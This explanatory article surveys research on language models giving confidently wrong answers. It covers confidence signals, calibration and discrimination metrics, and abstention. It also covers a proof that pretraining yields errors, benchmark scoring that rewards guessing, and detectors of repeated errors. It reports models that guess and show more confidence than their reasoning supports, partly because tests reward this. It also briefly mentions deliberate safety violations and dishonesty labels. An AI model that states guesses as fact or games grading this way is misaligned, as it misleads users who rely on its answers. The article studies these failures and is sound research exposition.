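# Confidently wrong answers from language models

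## What it means for a language model to be confidently wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text, usually in reply to a question or an instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Some of the answers they give are false, and many of the false answers are as fluent and specific as the true ones and show no sign of doubt. Researchers call this failure overconfidence or hallucination, among other names, and it affects when people can rely on what a model writes.

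Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three language models for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and said it was completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's model gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005. Meta's Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, and nothing in the wording of the answers gave a reader reason to check them.

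Whether ChatGPT was "sure" of its title depends on what one measures. Several signals from a language model could be taken as confidence, and they do not always match.

### Where the probabilities come from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The program running the model then uses a separate rule to pick one token, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. It can also draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.80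 to "Canberra" and 0.15 to "Sydney". A random draw from these probabilities will produce "Sydney" about one time in seven, and the sentence will read just as smoothly.

Every answer therefore comes with a number like this 0.15, which is the probability that a particular word comes next. The number looks like a degree of certainty, but only testing can show whether it also tracks how likely the statement is to be true.

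### Four signals of confidence

The first signal is the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Most answers contain several tokens, so researchers have to reduce their probabilities to one value. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. Others use only the first token. The token probability also depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang took the answers that five open models had given on four sets of questions and measured the token probability of those same answers in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt under which the models had originally written the answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability of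 the final answer then depends on that reasoning too.

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated attempts at a question that give the same answer. If a model answers "Canberra" on eight tries out of ten, the agreement is 80%. With longer answers, someone has to decide which ones count as the same, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" should match. One popular measure, semantic entropy, groups the attempts by meaning and computes how widely they are spread across the groups.

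One can also ask a model how confident it is. Its stated confidence is the number or rating it gives in response. Kim and Kang, for instance, ask for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that it is correct. The model generates this number token by token, like the rest of its output, and the number shares some patterns with human text. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to round to the nearest 5%, and that their stated confidence averaged 88% across its question sets.

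Finally, confidence can mean tone, or how sure the wording sounds when nobody has asked for a rating. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, code tone on three levels, from hedged ("I think", "might") through qualified ("likely", or any plain statement) to assertive ("definitely"). Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, score 115 such expressions from 0.50 for a "toss-up" to 0.99 for "definite", using an average of 336 human ratings for each. These human scores do not transfer well to models. When Duan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to use the expressions while solving school mathematics problems, the scores predicted which answers were right worse than chance.

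Tone is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user always sees. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that providers often hide token probabilities, that repeated sampling costs money, and that a score out of 100 is odd in conversation. Researchers can lack token probabilities too. The service Sadi and colleagues used to query their models returned an empty field for them on every call, so they had only the wording to work with.

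Signals of a model's confidence can disagree on a single question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01"; the true date is in autumn. Each answer was a bare date with no hedging, and because the model was told to answer only if it knew, each implied a claim to know. Yet no two answers agreed. Nobody measured the token probabilities, but if the model had put 0.9 on any one date, ordinary random sampling would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time. They also didn't ask the model to state its confidence, which might well have been high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit that measured stated confidence and token probability on the same answers, found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability and 60 to 78 points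 above the share of answers that were right.

A claim that a model was "confident" is therefore incomplete until it names the signal.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be good in two separate ways, and it can have either quality without the other.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, then of all the answers it gives at 90%, 90% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

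ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and n the number in all. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers at 65% and gets 60% of them right. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

A model's ECE depends on the questions used to measure it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested stated confidence on logical proofs. For GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, it found a gap of only 0.008 between confidence and accuracy at the highest of five confidence levels. *MSQA* (2026) tested factual questions from many languages and cultures. A high-effort version of GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 34.1 on a scale of 100, the best result the paper singled out, while Qwen3-Next had an ECE of 68.2. Most models in that test were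 right only 20% to 50% of the time even when their stated confidence exceeded 90%. Models can also be underconfident. On the easiest level of one task in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time.

A model's confidence should also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

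A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and an ECE of zero. But 100 such answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and both answers in every pair have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence scores are therefore useless for deciding which answer to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* with a model stuck at 60%, and argue that the field has focused too much on calibration and too little on discrimination.

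AUROC measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it can miss errors made with high confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers at 99% confidence and 50 wrong answers at 97%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but a person who accepts anything above 95% will accept all 50 wrong answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) criticizes ranking measures for this reason.

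Whether token probability works better than stated confidence can depend on which prompt precedes the answer when the probability is measured. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. For the same answers, token probability scored 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the original prompt.

### Declining to answer

A model can abstain by writing "I don't know", declining to answer, or asking what the user meant. A person or a piece of software can also impose abstention by discarding every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

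Coverage and selective risk should be reported together, because a model can achieve a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing. Sadi and colleagues report both for five open models, which they asked 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key reference removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". On the full questions, coverage was 98.3% and selective risk was 39.1%. On the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, which lowered coverage to 66.3%, but selective risk still rose to 52.0%.

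How well abstention works depends on discrimination. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with good calibration, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers along with the wrong ones, which left roughly 40 questions in 100 answered. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. They put the values in the literature for realistic factual questions mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on how the confidence scores are distributed, but abstaining on the basis of a middling signal clearly discards many correct answers.

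### Confident errors, and how many to expect

A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence is above a specified threshold on a specified signal. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a high-confidence error when the stated confidence is at least 9 out of 10. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by leading models, sets the threshold at a stated confidence above 80 out of 100.

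The denominators also differ, which confuses readers more often than the thresholds do. The legal study divides by all cases, which gives 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* divides by the wrong answers only. Dividing by the confident answers would give the figure someone needs when deciding whether to believe a confident answer. For example, if 40 of 100 answers are wrong, 50 are above the confidence threshold and 20 are both, confident errors make up 20% of all answers, 50% of the wrong answers and 40% of the confident answers. The way answers are marked also changes the figure. When the audit rescored its disputed answers, the share of errors with stated confidence above 80 fell to about 50%, and it warns against quoting either figure without naming the scoring used.

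Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, so a confident error does not by itself show that something is wrong with the model. If such a model gives a million answers at 95% confidence, about 50,000 of them will be wrong. A collection of these errors, however large, is therefore not enough to distinguish this model from a bad one.

What calls for explanation is the excess: confident errors beyond the number that perfect calibration would allow. For the answers above the threshold,

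excess confident errors = number of answers × (average confidence − accuracy).

If those 100 answers at 95% contain 30 errors, 5 were expected and 25 are excess. The formula only makes sense for a signal that can be read as a probability of being right. Stated confidence can be read that way, but token probability can only on a generous interpretation, and tone can only after someone has converted the words into numbers.

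*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) scored models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to its summary, models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time when their confidence was 90% or more. Calibrated models would be wrong at most 10% of the time, so this is at least 5 to 22 excess errors per hundred forecasts. The paper's table for the same confidence range shows a much higher error rate for one version of GPT-5.2, which is hard to reconcile with the summary. The model made 104 forecasts with an average confidence of 95.9%, and 33.7% of them were right. That would be about 69 errors, when a calibrated model would make about 4.

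Calibration is an average over questions, so a count of excess errors can miss errors concentrated in one subject. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence. All 90 answers on general matters are right, and 5 of the 10 on drug doses are wrong. The model is right 95% of the time overall, so it has no excess errors. But for a nurse who asks only about doses, half of the answers given with 95% confidence are wrong.

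### Hallucinations, lies and guesses

"Hallucination", the common word for false output from a language model, is too broad. In early usage it meant text unfaithful to a source document, while Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported doing so in their own work.

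Kim and colleagues, like Yona and colleagues, would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. But by "confident", Kim and colleagues mean only that the response does not openly express uncertainty. DeepSeek's three birthdays are hallucinations under this definition, although the model's confidence, measured by agreement between samples, was about as low as it could be. The term "confident error", used with the name of the signal that measures confidence, is clumsier but safer.

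Being confidently wrong differs from lying, which, as most people use the word, requires the speaker to believe one thing and assert another in order to deceive. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) take up an older distinction between answers that are false and answers that do not match the model's internal "beliefs", and they call the second kind dishonest. That label seems too strong for what they observed, which was small models getting trivia questions wrong with no evident motive to mislead. Yona and colleagues instead call errors made with real internal certainty "honest mistakes". They cite an experiment in which training a model to confess to deliberate safety violations did not lead it to admit factual errors, and infer that a model cannot report an error it does not represent as one. This is some evidence that factual errors and deception have different sources, though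 training can fail for many reasons.

If a model words a wrong answer as a guess, the answer isn't a confident error when confidence is judged by tone. A reader who sees "I'm not certain, but possibly 3 July" knows to check the date, and Yona and colleagues would treat the answer as a hypothesis. Hedging only helps if it is selective. A model that hedges every answer, like one that gives 70% confidence every time, doesn't show the reader which answers are more likely to be wrong. In practice, hedging barely separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 in Sadi and colleagues' data.

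### Whether the model had the answer

Two equally confident wrong answers can have different causes. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and usually give it correctly, but fail to this time. Simhi and colleagues classify errors by this distinction and by whether the model was certain, which gives four kinds of error.

The researchers tested whether the model knew an answer by asking each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six responses were correct, and as not knowing it if none were. Under 6% of questions fell in between. They then asked the known questions again with a different opening, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the first token's probability, its lead over the second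 most likely token, and semantic entropy, and set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

The table's answers about Greenland and the Java Trench are real cases from *HACK*. The paper gives no certainty figures for them, so the probabilities are invented to show where each answer would fall. The other two examples are adapted from Kalai and colleagues' questions.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
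|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | *Certainty misalignment.* Llama-3.1-8B normally names the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After an instruction to be truthful it answers "Arctic fox", with probability 0.90. | *Hesitation.* Mistral-7B normally places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean. After a similar instruction it answers "Pacific Ocean", with probability 0.45 against 0.40 for "Indian". |
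| **Lacks the knowledge** | *Uninformed guess.* A model never produces the true title of Kalai's dissertation, and gives the same false title on nine tries in ten. | *Informed hedging.* A model never produces Kalai's true birthday, and gives a different wrong date on each try. |

The last name is unfortunate because answers in that cell don't have to be hedged in their wording. Simhi and colleagues measure certainty using probabilities and repeated samples. DeepSeek's unhedged dates would belong in that cell, though three attempts are limited evidence.

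Simhi and colleagues used steering to check whether the knowledge row is real or an artefact of asking six times. They added a vector to the model's internal activations to push them from the pattern typical of wrong answers towards the pattern typical of right ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the fact is already present. On a large set of trivia questions, it corrected between 13% and 21% of the errors in the "has the knowledge" row and between 5% and 7% in the other. The difference supports the division, although steering left most errors in both rows uncorrected.

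The boundary between missing and accessible facts depends on the test. Kim and colleagues use a similar but looser test, counting a fact as accessible if any rewording of the question, or any change of instruction or sampling setting, produces the right answer even once. Under this rule, trying more rewordings can only move facts from missing to accessible, so the count of missing facts is always an upper limit. They find that the labels settle after about ten rewordings. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it. They also used models that were small by current standards, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and provoked the errors on purpose.

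The division is still useful in practice. If the model lacks the fact, someone has to supply it through a document or further training. Rewording the question may be enough when the model already has the fact, and Kim and colleagues found existing remedies far more effective on errors of this kind. Whether anyone notices the error depends on how certain the model is. A filter that flags uncertain answers can catch the hesitant error about the Java Trench but will miss the confident one about the Arctic fox. Simhi and colleagues found errors like the Arctic fox one, where a model knows the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one, in every model they tested.

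## Why training leads models to answer confidently when they do not know

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a base model to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, preferences between answers, and problems that a program can grade. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every document is true. They argue that post-training fails to remove these errors because the usual tests reward guessing.

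### Why a base model makes errors

The proof connects writing a response to the simpler task of judging whether a response is valid. A model that often misjudges validity will also write errors, at roughly twice the rate of its misjudgments.

Take all the plausible responses and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The generation error rate, err, is the total probability that the model gives to responses in E. For the classification test, draw half of the items from the training text, which by assumption is all valid, and pick the other half at random from E. The language model itself serves as the classifier. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

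err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them more than 10% of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid responses that make up 30% of the training text. A calibrated model then puts about 30% of its probability on responses the classifier rejects. Valid responses hold very little of this, at most 1/|E| each, so nearly all of it is on rejected errors. Adding the two, the model writes errors about 40% of the time. The classifier got 10% of one half of the test wrong and 30% of the other, so its overall error rate is 20%, half the model's.

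The two correction terms limit where the bound is useful. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates, but for a yes/no question it is large enough to make the bound useless. When the model is answering questions, the ratio divides the largest number of valid responses to any question by the smallest number of errors for any question. The other term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it accepts and the share of the training text that those responses make up. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could fit its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. A small δ requires calibration only at a single threshold, which is a much weaker condition than a low expected calibration error (ECE).

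The bound is nearly exact for birthdays. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, which makes err_iiv 0.5 and δ 0. With "I don't know" as a second valid response, |V|/|E| is 2/364, so the error rate must be at least 99.5%. Random guessing has an error rate of 99.7%.

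A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, such a model has a δ of 1, and the bound no longer implies any errors. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of the text people write.

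### Why facts seen once set a floor

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen them can only guess. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts and make strict assumptions about them. Each question has one right answer, which is chosen at random, independently of the others, and can be written in only one way. The training text contains right answers and "I don't know" but no mistakes, and later questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text.

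Under these assumptions, a base model's error rate is at least about the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound applies even to a model that remembers every birthday it has seen, because the errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. It does not imply that models cannot learn a fact from one mention. Singletons give an estimate of how many such unseen people there are. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples in a sample are the only ones of their kind, then about 20% of further examples will be of kinds not in the sample.

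The full bound subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The correction for N is larger than it looks. With a million examples it comes to about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, even with δ at zero. With 100 million examples the guarantee rises to 18%.

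Models also make errors when no fact is missing. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time. The letters are in the question, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

Relaxing the proof's assumptions could lower or raise the minimum error rate. Few real facts are completely arbitrary. A model can use a researcher's field, for instance, to narrow down the title of their dissertation. But real documents contain mistakes and state the same fact in several ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. A more serious objection is that the proof covers base models, while the public mostly uses models that have been through post-training. The proof does not rule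 out teaching a model to say "I don't know" during post-training.

The proof also explains errors better than it explains confidence. A calibrated base model that doesn't know a birthday gives each date a tiny probability, so its answers vary, as DeepSeek's did. The answers still sound confident, presumably because people rarely hedge when they write down a birthday. To give wrong answers high probability too often, a model has to lose its calibration, which often seems to happen in post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model is well calibrated and that the model is less calibrated after reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs).

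### Why tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60. The second guesses on them and ranks higher, with an average score of 64 and 36 wrong answers.

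Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rate such a response below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the tests developers care about most reward guessing.

They propose to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability c of being right can then expect

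c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With this penalty the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

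Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a bold model scores better when the penalty is low and a cautious one when it is high. A single model can do well at every threshold if it is told the penalty and adjusts how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues admit that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, since the actual harm of an error depends on who is asking and why.

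The grading argument has weaker support than the proof about pretraining, because Kalai and colleagues infer it from scoring rules and do not train models under different rules to see whether the models change. The argument is also better at explaining why models guess than why their guesses sound certain. A grader that only checks the date could give "possibly 3 July" the same point as "3 July", so the pressure to drop the hedge depends on the grader. Penalizing wrong answers changes how confident a model must be for answering to improve its expected score, but it does not make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A high confidence threshold would therefore still withhold many right answers, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

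### What post-training does to abstention

Experiments on post-training give the grading argument some support. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, along with others that do not. A typical question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. They made some of the questions by deleting all but the final sentence of mathematics and science problems. They measured how often models abstained when they should have, counting caveats and requests for clarification as abstention. Nobody could give a definite answer to many of these questions, so they test something slightly different from whether a model can recognise a gap in its own knowledge.

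To separate the effects of different kinds of training, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers, but it got worse in the last stage, when the model earned rewards for output that a program could verify as correct. That stage brings something like binary grading into training, and they suspect the clear-cut reward caused the decline. This doesn't explain the results on problems with missing details, where abstention had already dropped sharply at the first stage, possibly because the example answers included few such problems.

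Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, were worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average across two such pairs, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. One reasoning model, s1.1, became more accurate when it had more room to reason, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

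The doubt missing from a final answer was often present in the model's reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty while reasoning, or invented the missing details, and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent, to some degree, whether a problem is solvable, but still fail to abstain when it isn't. In both cases, a user who reads only the final answer sees more confidence than the model's reasoning supports.

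An instruction listing the situations in which a model should not answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly increasing needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes how models reason about uncertainty. Still, the result shows that part of the problem is models' default behavior, and it fits the proposal to state the grading rules in the question. The models in these experiments are now old. Their size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, so making models larger would probably not have solved the problem on its own.

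### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows how newer models choose between guessing and abstaining. Models answer difficult factual questions from memory in fields such as law, health, business and software. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses that were wrong, out of all those that were wrong, partly right or abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses one point, as it would under Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5.

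In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model at the start of November 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 22% of all questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on only 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have got just under 59% right and just under 5% wrong. The table also shows how the same answers would score under other penalties.

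| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 68% | just under 59% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | just under 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 24% | about 7% |
| Score with no penalty (t = 0) | 68 | about 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
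| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | about 2 | about 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | about −130 | about 18 |

Gemini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. The lower rows are only a recalculation, and either model might have abstained more if the question had stated a heavy penalty. The benchmark also doesn't measure how confident the models were. The 22% are wrong answers given instead of abstaining, and some may not be confident errors by any particular measure of confidence.

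The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get fully right, not among all its answers. In every hundred questions, Fable gets 22 wrong and abstains or is only partly right on another ten, so its rate is 22/32, or 69%. The rate can rise when a model improves. If Fable learned the answers to five of those ten questions, it would give no additional wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 22/27, or 81%. A model that knows little can also have a low rate if it is cautious about answering. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

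Models have improved considerably on this test. At its launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found all but three models more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best net scores were barely above zero. The current version is harder because the company has removed questions that became too easy. The launch results count against a simple version of the grading argument. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate below 30%, while the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about three times as high. Their developers all faced much the same leaderboards, so leaderboards alone can't have determined how much each model guessed.

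Some of the grading has also changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the company's overall model ranking, and avoiding hallucination another 5%. This is a modest version of the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues wanted added to rankings developers already follow.

Results from 2026 show no steady movement towards abstention. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain and that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, although its net score improved by 7 points. Changes this large between neighbouring versions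 suggest that developers' choices strongly affect how readily a model guesses.

Claude Fable 5.1 is an example of how more guessing can increase both right and wrong answers. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Each additional right answer came with about one additional wrong one, so the net score did not change.

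## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time it is asked

Someone who suspects that a model is guessing can ask it the same question again. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the disagreement showed that at least two were wrong. Guesses like these tend to vary, while a model should repeat a fact it has learned well. Many methods for catching false answers rely on this test, which requires repeated attempts but no access to the model's internals. They work well on guesses, but models also repeat some false answers every time.

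### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns this test into a number. A program draws several answers to one question, with enough randomness for them to differ. It then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each one logically follows from the other, which a second, smaller language model can judge. Finally it computes how widely the answers spread over the groups:

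entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c. (Some versions weight each answer by its token probability instead of counting all answers equally.) If ten attempts give ten different answers, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. If eight say Canberra and two say Sydney, it is 0.50. A filter built on this measure rejects any answer whose entropy is above some threshold.

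Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" every time, sometimes as "It's Sydney" and sometimes as "The capital is Sydney". All ten answers fall into one group, so that group's probability p(c) is 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. Ten answers of "Canberra" would also have an entropy of 0, so no entropy threshold can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one. Drawing a hundred answers instead of ten wouldn't help, because it would only provide stronger evidence that the model usually answers "Sydney".

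### Errors that survive fifteen more attempts

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are and how well existing methods catch them. When a model's answer under greedy decoding was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

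Requiring all 15 draws to agree is less strict than it sounds, because a temperature of 0.5 favours the most likely answer. For an answer one token long, it squares the probabilities and rescales them. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.80, against a single rival at 0.20, comes up 94% of the time, and all 15 draws agree on it about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, they would all agree on it only 3.5% of the time. Some of the self-consistent errors are therefore probably answers to which the model gave only a fairly high probability, and sampling at a higher temperature would have produced other answers as well.

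Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in two families of open models, Qwen (five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama (four sizes from 1 to 70 billion). The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

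The number of wrong answers that models repeat every time can stay flat as models get larger even if the questions they get wrong change. A larger model may correct some of the errors that a smaller model repeats, but repeat a single wrong answer to questions where the smaller one gave varying answers. Whether or not the questions change, a user of the larger model gets fewer wrong answers, but asking again exposes a smaller fraction of them. Tan and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

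They then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The second prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. The third is semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained on labeled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Each detector was tested separately on telling self-consistent errors from right answers and inconsistent errors from right answers. To keep the comparison fair, the two tests used equal numbers of errors. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models and two question sets.

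| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Lowest and highest result on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Model's own true/false verdict | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

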